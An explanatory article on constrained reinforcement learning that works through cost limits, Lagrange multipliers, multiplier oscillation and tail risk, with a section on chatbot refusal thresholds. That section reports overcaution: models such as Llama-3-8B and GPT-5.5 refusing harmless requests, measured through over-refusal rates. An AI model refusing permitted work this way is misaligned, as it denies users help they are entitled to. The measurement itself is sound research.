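# How the tightness of a safety threshold changes what AI systems learn and how well it holds up

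## What are tight and slack safety limits?

A safety limit is a ceiling on some measure of the harm an AI system may cause while doing its job. Developers set these limits because the behaviour that scores highest on a task is often behaviour they do not want. A robot rewarded for speed will run as fast as it can, even when people are in the way, and a chatbot rewarded for being helpful will also help people who mean harm. With a limit, developers train the system to perform as well as it can while staying under the ceiling. The lower the ceiling, the tighter the limit. A limit is slack if the highest-scoring behaviour already falls under the ceiling, because the limit then makes no difference to what the system should do.

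In constrained reinforcement learning, which mostly concerns robots and other control problems, the designer writes down the safety limit as a number. The limit is harder to see in language models. A chatbot, or a filter in front of it, declines requests whose estimated harm reaches a level called the refusal threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

### A robot with a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) it uses to choose actions. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events or time spent in unsafe states. Because cost is separate from reward, the designers of a delivery robot, for example, don't have to decide in advance how many on-time deliveries would make up for a collision.

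In the Point Goal task from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot benchmark, a small sphere earns reward for reaching goals in an arena with twelve hazard zones. It can roll through the zones, but each step inside one adds cost, and the cost is higher nearer the centre. With PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, the sphere averaged a reward of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4 per run. With a version of PPO that takes cost into account, and a cost limit of 25, it averaged 34.3 and 24.9, which is about 6% less reward and three quarters less cost. Many such tasks descend from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark where agents incur cost for entering hazard zones, touching pillars, knocking over vases, crossing walls or going too fast.

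The formal model behind these tasks is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a cost function c and a cost limit d. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

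$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

where s and a are the state and the action at time t. In words: get as much total reward as possible on average, while total cost, on average, comes to at most d. Papers differ on a detail. Tomilin and colleagues require the bound to hold from every starting state, whereas Ji and colleagues average over starting states. The costs that Tomilin and colleagues compare with the limit of 25 are plain totals per run, without the discount.

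The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, so the limit does not cap the cost of any single run. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine runs and 250 in the tenth has an average cost of 25, which meets a limit of 25.

### Binding limits, slack limits and margin

A limit is binding if some policy that breaks it would earn more reward than the best policy it permits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call such a problem "tempting" in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. If no such policy exists, the limit is slack, and the designer could drop it and train for reward alone.

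A quick way to check whether a limit is tight or slack is to train an agent that ignores cost and compare its cost with the limit. In Point Goal, such an agent incurs a cost of 100.4, so a limit of 25 is tight. In Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot steps along a path dotted with hazard zones, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO incurs a cost of only 15.0, so the same limit looks slack. A small change to the task can turn a slack limit into a tight one. In their Humanoid Height task, a humanoid robot moves forward and incurs a cost whenever its centre of mass rises above a set height. PPO averaged a cost of 20.2 when that height was 1.30 metres, which is within the limit, and 52.1 when it was 1.15 metres.

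The result of this check depends on the algorithm, though. On the 1.30-metre version, SAC, another algorithm that ignores cost, reached a cost above 25. A limit may therefore look slack only because the agent never found the behaviour that earns more reward at a higher cost.

Margin is the gap between a policy's cost and its limit. The sphere trained with cost-aware PPO had a cost of 24.9 against a limit of 25, a margin of 0.1. On the same task, a cost-aware version of SAC settled at a cost of 5.4, a margin of 19.6, and earned less reward. When a limit is binding, the best policy in theory uses its whole allowance, so a wide margin can reflect incomplete learning as much as caution.

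Some binding limits restrict a policy more than others. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) plots reward against cost for policies trained with 25 different cost weights on each of eight tasks. For a robot that moves in a circle near a boundary, reward drops steeply once the allowed cost falls below about 20, but barely changes above that. For a one-legged hopper with a speed limit, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. How restrictive a limit is therefore depends on where it falls on the task's curve, which can't be determined from the number alone.

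### Two ways to make a constraint stricter

A designer can tighten a safety constraint by lowering the cost limit or by enlarging the region that counts as unsafe. In one experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained the cost-aware PPO at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 on unchanged tasks. Elsewhere they kept the limit at 25 and moved the boundary of the unsafe region, for example by cutting a humanoid's speed limit from 1.41 metres per second to 1.06 and then 0.71.

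Lowering the cost limit is different from lowering the speed limit. A humanoid that always runs at 1.40 metres per second under a speed limit of 1.41 has a cost of zero. If the cost limit dropped from 25 to 15, or even to 0, the humanoid would still meet it without changing its behaviour. If the speed limit dropped to 1.06, it would have to slow down.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023) varied the size of the safe region and the cost limit separately. Their simulated robot hand had to reach for a ball while staying inside an invisible cylinder, and each time it strayed outside, it incurred a cost of 0.01. In one set of runs, they held the cost limit at 0.25 and shrank the cylinder's radius from 0.15 to 0.05 and then 0.03. In another, they held the radius at 0.05 and cut the limit from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0.1. Both changes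 made the hand need more practice to master the task. They measured learning speed and violations but did not test the trained policies under changed conditions, so the experiment provides evidence about behaviour but not robustness.

Jain and colleagues also raised the cost of each violation to 10 and the cost limit to 250, which allows about as many violations as a cost of 0.01 and a limit of 0.25. A cost limit is meaningful only when the cost of each violation is known.

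### A chatbot with a refusal threshold

Someone asks a chatbot for help in creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, declined. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give this as a typical mistake from their audit of 21 language models, and their definitions are convenient ones. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to engage. If it does answer, the answer is either safe or unsafe. Two rates follow:

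- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
- The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely.

A harmless response to a harmful request, such as a warning or a correction, counts as safe even if the model doesn't refuse. The harmful compliance rate can therefore be lower than the share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse.

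Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance rates across 21 models. If the models differed only in strictness, those with a lower rate of one would have a higher rate of the other. Some pairs fit that pattern. On a set of test requests called OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 11.12% and a harmful compliance rate of 0.30%, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. But Qwen-2.5-7B was low on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B was high on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a raw refusal rate doesn't separate that ability from strictness.

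Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, can pull them apart, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

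Here d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and c is its refusal threshold. These symbols are unrelated to the cost limit d and the cost function. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and another refuses 80% and 2%. Both have a d′ of about 2.9, but c is about −0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The first model is therefore stricter, although the two separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well.

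Companies choose strict settings on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It also said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" on cybersecurity and accepted that its filters would keep blocking some benign uses. "Margin" here means extra room around the requests the filters are meant to stop, so widening it is more like enlarging the unsafe region than lowering a cost limit.

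Over-refusal can be much higher in a specialised field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of leading models on biology prompts, three models refused more than half of the prompts that the test's designers wrote as legitimate research requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of these benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. Strictness alone would not produce that ordering, so the model must also have misjudged which prompts were risky.

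### Three meanings of "close to the boundary"

Researchers describe a system as "close to the boundary" in at least three senses, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

In the first sense, a policy's average cost is near its cost limit. Because cost is totaled over a run, a sphere that crosses the middle of one hazard zone and stays well away from the others can reach the limit even though it is far from danger for most of the run.

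In the second sense, the agent spends its time in physical states near the edge of the unsafe region, such as just under the speed limit or close to a wall. Its cost can still be zero, like that of the humanoid running at 1.40 metres per second. Liu and colleagues' Car-Run task seems to provide an example. A simulated car earns reward for driving fast and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit or crossing a side boundary. Their trained policy had an average cost of only 0.16. When they fed it slightly wrong observations, with the errors chosen to do the most damage, the cost rose to about 184 and the reward rose from 561 to 625. A car that had been driving just under its speed limit would behave this way. Closeness to the unsafe region may not be the whole explanation, since their mathematical bound on the damage also depends on how sharply the policy's actions change when its observations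 do.

For language models, the phrase has a third meaning, that a request is close to the line between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a holiday show or building explosives, and the wording would be the same in both cases. In the paper of the same name, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that the models behind ChatGPT had traditionally learned to either comply fully or refuse outright, which works poorly for such requests.

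This closeness can be measured when a classifier gives each request a score. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes an intervention that made three language models refuse more harmful requests in a range of languages. The harmless requests that the models began refusing were closer to the classifier's threshold than those they still answered. The harmful requests that still got through were also closer to it than those the intervention caught. Distance from the threshold did not account for every error. For one of the models, Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse.

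### Strategy and robustness are separate questions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it is used in. A robot may have to work with a worn motor, a slippery floor or a noisy sensor. A chatbot may receive a request that is oddly phrased, is in a language it rarely saw in training, or has an empty picture attached, as in the title of the blank-image paper.

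Does a tighter limit lead a system to learn a different strategy, or only a more cautious version of the same one? And does it change how the system fails under distribution shift?

A change of strategy does not by itself make a system more robust. Suppose a tighter limit makes the rolling sphere weave between hazard zones instead of cutting through them. If the new route stays well clear of the zones, a small error in the sphere's estimated position does no harm. If the route passes through a narrow gap between two zones, the same error puts the sphere inside one. The error would have little effect on a sphere that cut straight through, because it was already entering the zones. Robustness can also change while the strategy stays the same, as when a humanoid keeps its gait but runs a little slower.

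It is also hard to decide which of two policies fails worse. Suppose that under some shift, a policy with a cost limit of 15 reaches a cost of 30, and a policy with a limit of 35 reaches 45. The tighter policy reaches twice its limit and the looser one exceeds its limit by less than a third, but the tighter one still does less harm in total.

Showing that tightness itself affects robustness requires training policies that differ only in their limit, then testing them all under the same shift. Tomilin and colleagues compared limits of 15, 25 and 35, but measured reward and cost only under training conditions. The Car-Run experiment changed the observations and kept the limit fixed, so it shows how badly a policy with almost no cost can fail, but not whether a tighter limit would have helped.

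## Why does the best policy use up its whole allowance?

When a safety limit reduces the reward a policy can earn, the best policy's average cost equals the limit. A policy with a lower average cost could occasionally take a riskier option that earns more reward, and do so more often until its average cost reached the limit. Liu and colleagues give a short proof of this, which assumes that a policy may choose at random and that the limit applies to cost averaged over runs.

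### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip every day and can take any of three routes.

| Route | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

With no limit, the robot would take C every day, so any limit below 10 binds.

At a limit of 1, A is the only route that fits by itself, and it earns 4. The robot can do better by tossing a coin each morning and taking A on heads and B on tails, for an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 6. At a limit of 6, B fits by itself and earns 8, but it leaves 4 units of the limit unused. Tossing a coin between B and C raises the average cost to 6 and the average reward to 9. At a limit of 12, the robot takes C every day and leaves 2 units unused, because no route earns more than C.

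### The mixing proof

Let R(π) and C(π) be the average total reward and cost of a policy π, and let d be the limit on cost. Suppose the limit binds and the best permitted policy, π\*, has a cost below d. Because the limit binds, some other policy π′ has a higher reward than π\*. The cost of π′ must exceed d, since otherwise π′ would be permitted and π\* would not be the best.

Now toss a biased coin before each run. With probability α, follow π′ for the whole run, and otherwise follow π\*, where

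$$\alpha=\frac{d-C(\pi^*)}{C(\pi')-C(\pi^*)}$$

This number lies strictly between 0 and 1, because d is between the two costs. The average cost and reward of the mixture are

$$\alpha\,C(\pi')+(1-\alpha)\,C(\pi^*)=d$$

$$\alpha\,R(\pi')+(1-\alpha)\,R(\pi^*)>R(\pi^*)$$

The mixture stays within the limit and earns more than π\*, so π\* was not the best permitted policy. The best policy must therefore use its whole allowance, d.

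If the limit is 1, the starting policy is route A and π′ is route B, then α is 1/2, which gives the coin toss above. The proof also works with route C as π′. Then α is 1/10 and the average reward is 4.6, which is higher than for A alone but lower than for the mixture of A and B. So the proof rules out any policy with allowance to spare, but it doesn't identify the best mixture.

The robot needs random choice to use up its whole allowance. If it had to stick to one route, it would take A at a limit of 1, leaving a margin of 1, and B at a limit of 6, leaving a margin of 4. Liu and colleagues allow this random choice by giving the policy an extra input, a 0 or 1 that stays fixed for the whole run. They note that most environments don't need it, because some ordinary policy already meets the limit exactly. For example, a robot that can drive at any speed has plenty of options in between, unlike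 one with three fixed routes.

A policy that lands on the limit might still get less reward than the mixture. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, used a result that solves this problem. They describe each policy by its occupation measure, which is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares. Any blend of two occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy. So for every coin toss between two policies, a single policy that randomises at each step has the same average reward and cost.

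A neural network can only approximate most policies, and Paternain and colleagues allow for that too. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, it can match that policy's occupation measure to within ε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that bound is 100ε. The result then holds approximately if the network is flexible enough.

### The price of allowed cost

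Many training algorithms look for the constrained optimum by putting a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and the algorithm maximises the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,[C(\pi)-d]$$

A policy loses λ for each unit of cost above the limit and gains λ for each unit below it. Once λ is fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step.

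Let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at a given λ. It can't be lower than the best reward under the limit, because a permitted policy never loses anything from the cost term. So every λ gives an upper bound on the best reward, and the most useful λ is the one with the lowest bound. For the robot with a limit of 1,

$$g(\lambda)=\max(4,\;8-2\lambda,\;10-10\lambda)+\lambda$$

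where the three terms in brackets belong to routes A, B and C. At λ = 1 the bound is 7, at λ = 2 it is 6, and at λ = 3 it is 7 again. The lowest bound is 6, which is exactly what the mixture of A and B earns.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the lowest bound equals the best reward if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit. The second requirement is called Slater's condition. Without random mixing, the robot's bound would still be 6, but its best reward would be 4.

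A limit of 0 fails Slater's condition because no route has a cost below 0. In this small example the bound is still exact, but any λ of 2 or more achieves it. An algorithm that raises λ after every violation and lowers it only when cost is below the limit would therefore never lower λ.

From here there is a second way to show that the best policy spends its whole allowance. Let λ\* be the multiplier with the lowest bound. Then

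$$R(\pi^*)=g(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;R(\pi^*)+\lambda^*[d-C(\pi^*)]\;\ge\;R(\pi^*)$$

The equality is Paternain and colleagues' result. The first inequality holds because g is the maximum over all policies, and the second because neither λ\* nor the margin can be negative. Since the two ends are the same, the term in the middle has to vanish:

$$\lambda^*[d-C(\pi^*)]=0$$

This condition is called complementary slackness, and Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, treat it as a general property of constrained problems in which the bound is exact. The multiplier or the margin must be zero. If the multiplier were zero, π\* would earn as much as any policy could without a limit, so the limit would not bind. A binding limit therefore has a positive multiplier and leaves no margin.

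### The multiplier as a slope

Write R\*(d) for the best average reward at limit d. For the robot,

$$R^*(d)=\begin{cases}4+2d & 0\le d\le 2\\ 8+0.25\,(d-2) & 2\le d\le 10\\ 10 & d\ge 10\end{cases}$$

The slope is 2 at a limit of 1, 0.25 at a limit of 6 and 0 at a limit of 12, and these are the multipliers at those limits. The match is general. Take any other limit d′ and any policy that meets it. By the definition of the Lagrangian, the policy's reward is L(π, λ\*) + λ\*[C(π) − d]. The first term is at most R\*(d) and the policy's cost is at most d′, so

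$$R^*(d')\le R^*(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d)$$

A straight line of slope λ\* through the point (d, R\*(d)) therefore never passes below the curve. Boyd and Vandenberghe also draw the multiplier as the slope of a line that touches the edge of the set of achievable outcomes. Where the curve is smooth, the line is its tangent, and λ\* is the reward gained per extra unit of allowed cost. At a limit of 2, where the robot takes B every day, the curve has a corner, and any slope from 0.25 to 2 works as λ\*.

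The curve is also concave, meaning it never gets steeper as the limit rises. Paternain and colleagues prove this with another mixing argument. A fair coin toss between the best policies for two different limits gives a mixture that meets the limit halfway between the two and earns the average of their rewards. The best policy at the halfway limit must therefore earn at least that much. For limits of 1 and 6, the average of the best rewards is 7.5, while the best reward at 3.5 is 8.375.

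The robot first makes the switch that gains the most reward per unit of allowance. Switching from A to B uses half a unit of allowance for each unit of reward gained, while switching from B to C uses 4 units. The first unit of allowance therefore adds 2 to the reward, and each unit after the second adds only 0.25.

The true best-reward curve is concave, so it can't flatten and then steepen again, but the curve that Spoor and colleagues plotted for the one-legged hopper does. Unless the second steep stretch comes from the smoothing they applied, their trained policies in the flatter stretch earned less than choosing at random between policies from its two ends would have earned.

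### Why the multiplier doesn't settle the mixture

At a multiplier of λ = 2, route A scores 4 − 0 = 4 and route B scores 8 − 4 = 4, so every mixture of the two also scores 4. The average costs of these mixtures range from 0 to 2. If the multiplier is slightly above 2, A scores highest, and if it is slightly below 2, B does. No fixed multiplier makes the equal mixture score higher than all the others, even though it is the best policy when the limit is 1.

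Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the constrained optimum always maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*, but that other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. Each requirement has its own weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the third region as often as it can. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays permanently in that requirement's region. If both weights are 1, every policy gets the same score, so the weights don't determine which one to choose.

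This can make training swing back and forth. Suppose the limit is 1 and the training algorithm changes λ after each round by half the difference between the cost and the limit. If λ starts at 1.8, the robot chooses B, which costs 2, so λ rises to 2.3. The robot then chooses A, which costs 0, and λ falls back to 1.8. Over many rounds the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 6, as they should be. But a developer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either A, which uses none of the allowance, or B, which costs twice the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed the same swings in simulation, and their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent is in use.

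### What changes as the limit tightens

The table gives the best policy for the robot at six limits.

| Limit | Best policy | Reward | Multiplier | Margin | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 50%, B 50% | 6 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | B always | 8 | 0.25 to 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | B 75%, C 25% | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | B 50%, C 50% | 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | C always | 10 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
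| 12 | C always | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The margin is zero at every limit up to 10. It distinguishes slack limits from binding ones but can't show how tight a binding limit is. The multiplier can, since it is eight times as large at a limit of 1 as at a limit of 6. (A limit of 10 is a borderline case. It is slack, because no route earns more than C, but C happens to use all of it.)

Tightening the limit from 6 to 4 changes only how often the robot takes B and C, but tightening it from 6 to 1 replaces C with A. The switch happens at the corner of the curve, where the limit passes 2. Whether a cut changes which routes the robot uses therefore depends on whether it crosses 2, rather than on how large it is.

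Larger problems have a similar structure. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), a problem with one constraint and a fixed starting state has an optimal policy that chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) gives a version for W constraints, in which an optimal policy picks at random, at the start, from W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in a single state. The resulting runs can still look very different, since one turn at a junction may put a robot on another road.

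Liu and colleagues took the zero margin as a sign that optimal policies are vulnerable, and tested this by corrupting what trained policies observe. But the argument applies to every binding limit, whether tight or fairly loose. Suppose every route's cost rises by 20%. The best policies for limits of 1 and 6 now cost 1.2 and 7.2, so both exceed their limits by 20%. The policy for a limit of 12 rises from 10 to 12 and still complies. If every run instead costs one extra unit, the average cost doubles to 2 at a limit of 1 but only rises to 7 at a limit of 6. A slack limit gives some protection in both cases. Whether a tight limit is worse than a looser binding one depends on the kind of change, which the proof doesn't cover.

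### Half the runs can break an average limit

At a limit of 1, the robot exceeds the limit every time it takes B. At a limit of 6, it exceeds the limit by 4 units every time it takes C. In both cases, half of all runs exceed the limit, but the policy still complies because *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like most other work in the field, defines safety by the expected cost rather than the cost of each run.

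An optimal policy may even choose an action whose expected cost, given what has been observed, is over the limit. In an example from *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a rover has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. The more rewarding tunnel has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. The other tunnel is certain to be clear. The rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and its limit on expected cost is 5. The expected cost of the more rewarding tunnel is 8 after a rocky reading and 2 after a clear one. The average is 5, which is within the limit, so the optimal policy takes that tunnel whatever the sensor shows.

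In half of its runs, the rover enters a tunnel that it has good reason to think will break the limit, even though a safe one is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It happens because the limit applies only to the average cost expected at the start, so low costs after clear readings offset high costs after rocky ones. The rover doesn't choose at random, so banning random choice would not prevent this.

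Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how uneven trained policies are by averaging the cost of the worst 10% of runs, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Across nine combinations of algorithm and navigation task, each with a limit of 25, the CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

Most of those policies also had mean costs above 25, so averaging was not the only problem. The exception was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to respect the limit at every update. On a task where the agent steers to goals among hazards, its mean cost was 19 and its CVaR was 139. It earned a reward of only 2.9, while three other algorithms earned about 25, so its bad runs are unlikely to be risks that an optimal policy would take for more reward. The test runs used new layouts of the same tasks, so these figures describe behaviour under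 training conditions, not robustness to a shift.

### Limits on every state, every run or the worst runs

Some limits must hold from every starting state. The mixing proof then applies to each starting state separately, and the overall average can be well below the limit. Suppose the robot starts at the depot on half of all days, with the usual three routes, and next to the customer on the other half, when the trip has zero cost. If the limit of 6 applies to the average over all days, the robot can take C on every depot day, for an average cost of 5. If the limit applies to each starting state, the robot must mix B and C to average 6 on depot days, so its average cost over all days is 3.

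Ho and colleagues also apply the limit at every later point in a run, so the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within it. The rover must therefore take the clear tunnel after a rocky reading. Its expected cost is 0 in half of its runs and 2 in the other half, so the average is 1, below the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues proved that if any policy satisfies this rule, there is an optimal policy under it that involves no random choice.

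Under a stricter rule, no run may exceed the limit. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that mixing then no longer helps. Every run that a random policy might produce has to comply, so always choosing the most rewarding of its options does at least as well. The robot takes A at a limit of 1, leaving 1 unused, and B at a limit of 6, leaving 4 unused.

Under this rule the best-reward curve is a staircase, with jumps at 2 and 10. It is flat almost everywhere, so its slope no longer measures what extra allowance is worth. Spending a fixed allowance also becomes a packing problem, like choosing which items to fit in a knapsack, which McMahan and Zhu proved is NP-hard. To do well, the policy has to track how much of the allowance it has used. Otherwise it must be too cautious or risk going over. Training with a tighter average limit is no substitute,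 because the resulting policy's reward can be arbitrarily far below the best.

A limit on the worst 10% of runs falls in between, and mixing still helps, but only a little. At a limit of 1, the robot can take B on 5% of days and A on the rest. The worst 10% of its runs are then half A and half B, with an average cost of 1. At a limit of 6, it can take C on 5% of days and B on the rest.

| What the limit applies to | Limit of 1 | Limit of 6 |
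|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | A 50%, B 50%; reward 6, average cost 1 | B 50%, C 50%; reward 9, average cost 6 |
| Average of the worst 10% | A 95%, B 5%; reward 4.2, average cost 0.1 | B 95%, C 5%; reward 8.1, average cost 2.4 |
| Every run | A always; reward 4, average cost 0 | B always; reward 8, average cost 2 |

The best policy still uses its whole allowance in the middle row, but there the cost of its worst runs reaches the limit, while its average cost is far lower. This best-reward curve also has jumps. When the limit is just below 2, the robot can take B on almost 10% of days and earns about 4.4, but when the limit is exactly 2, it can take B every day and earns 8.

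A designer can also require the average cost to stay within the limit under the worst conditions in some range, such as the range of plausible friction levels. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* that the Lagrangian bound no longer exactly matches the best reward for such problems. They also show that policies based only on the current state can be suboptimal, because the best action may depend on what happened earlier in the run.

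The mixing argument still works if the system can choose randomly between two policies before each run. The mixture's worst-case cost is never more than the weighted average of the two policies' worst-case costs, so any allowance left over in the worst case can still be used to gain reward. The best policy's cost therefore reaches the limit under the worst conditions in the range, but can stay below it under milder ones.

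## How close to the limit do trained agents end up?

Trained agents usually end up close to their cost limit, either above or below it. Spoor and colleagues tested a standard training method on eight tasks with two limits each, and the agents' average costs were between 78% and 111% of the limit. Results were similar for tight and loose limits. Like the other studies below, this one measured cost and reward in the conditions the agents had trained in, so it provides evidence about behaviour but not robustness.

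### How training adjusts the multiplier

Nobody knows the right Lagrange multiplier in advance, so most Lagrangian algorithms adjust λ as they go. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a while (20,000 steps in Spoor and colleagues' experiments), and the algorithm averages the total cost per run.
2. The algorithm subtracts the limit d from that average. The difference, ξ, is positive if the cost is over the limit.
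3. It raises λ if ξ is positive and lowers λ if ξ is negative, but never below zero.
4. It updates the policy to earn more reward and incur less cost, counting each unit of cost as a loss of λ units of reward.

The simplest rule for the third step is gradient ascent:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,\xi_k)$$

Here k is the round number and η is a step size. With η at 0.035, the value Spoor and colleagues used, a cost of 35 against a limit of 25 raises λ by 0.35. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent breaks the limit if λ changes too slowly and becomes too cautious if λ changes too sharply.

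Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, replaced this rule with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool for holding a quantity such as temperature at a target. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that make up λ:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k)$$

The weights K are set by hand. I is the running total of ξ, with a floor of zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if cost fell. With only the integral term, λ depends on accumulated violations, much as it does under gradient ascent. The proportional term raises λ as soon as cost exceeds the limit. The derivative term raises λ whenever cost is climbing, even below the limit.

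### Why cost swings around the limit

The delivery robot with three routes swung between extremes because it switched routes completely whenever λ crossed 2. A neural network changes more gradually, but its cost can still swing because λ takes time to adjust.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the right value of the multiplier λ is 1. In each round, cost falls by 20(λ − 1), so it rises if λ is below 1. Gradient ascent adds 0.01 to λ for each unit of cost above the limit. The last row of the table shows what happens if each unit above the limit also adds a temporary 0.02 to λ, as a proportional term would.

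| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.36 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Cost, gradient ascent | 45 | 41.0 | 33.8 | 24.8 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Cost, with proportional term | 45 | 33.0 | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 21.5 |

Under gradient ascent, λ rises as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks when cost reaches the limit. Cost then keeps falling until λ is back near 1, and by then cost is about 5. By round 13, cost has returned to 45. With the proportional term, cost never drops below 17, and its next peak is only about 26.

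The same thing can be written as an equation. Let x be cost minus the limit, and suppose x changes at a rate of −a(λ − λ\*), where a is a positive constant. Gradient ascent then gives

$$\ddot{x}=-a\eta\,x$$

which describes a spring with no friction. The proportional and integral terms together give

$$\ddot{x}=-aK_P\,\dot{x}-aK_I\,x$$

where the first term on the right acts as friction. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise credits the proportional term with damping and the derivative term with anticipating violations.

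Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations, or overshoots that were slow to settle, in most of the simulated environments they tried. These oscillations are not confined to tight limits, since cost and reward on a task called DoggoButton1 oscillated at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Proportional control damped the swings at all four.

Researchers were still working on the delay in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. Gradient ascent and PID are special cases of it. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add a penalty that applies only while the policy is over the limit. The penalty is smaller where a slight change to the network's weights would change the cost a lot, since a strong correction there could overshoot.

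### Costs and limits on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues used four tasks in which a point-shaped robot navigates a plane and four in which a legged robot runs under a speed limit. They made their reward-cost curves by training with 25 fixed cost weights, or multipliers, between 0.1 and 10. They then picked two cost limits per task and trained policies for each limit with either a fixed multiplier chosen from the curves, gradient ascent, or a PID controller. They repeated everything with ten random seeds, which vary chance elements of training, for a total of 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

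The table gives the results for gradient ascent, averaged over the last 5% of training. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Task | Tighter limit | Cost | Reward | Looser limit | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 10 | 9.61 ± 2.43 | 42.43 ± 5.25 | 25 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 41.80 ± 10.25 |
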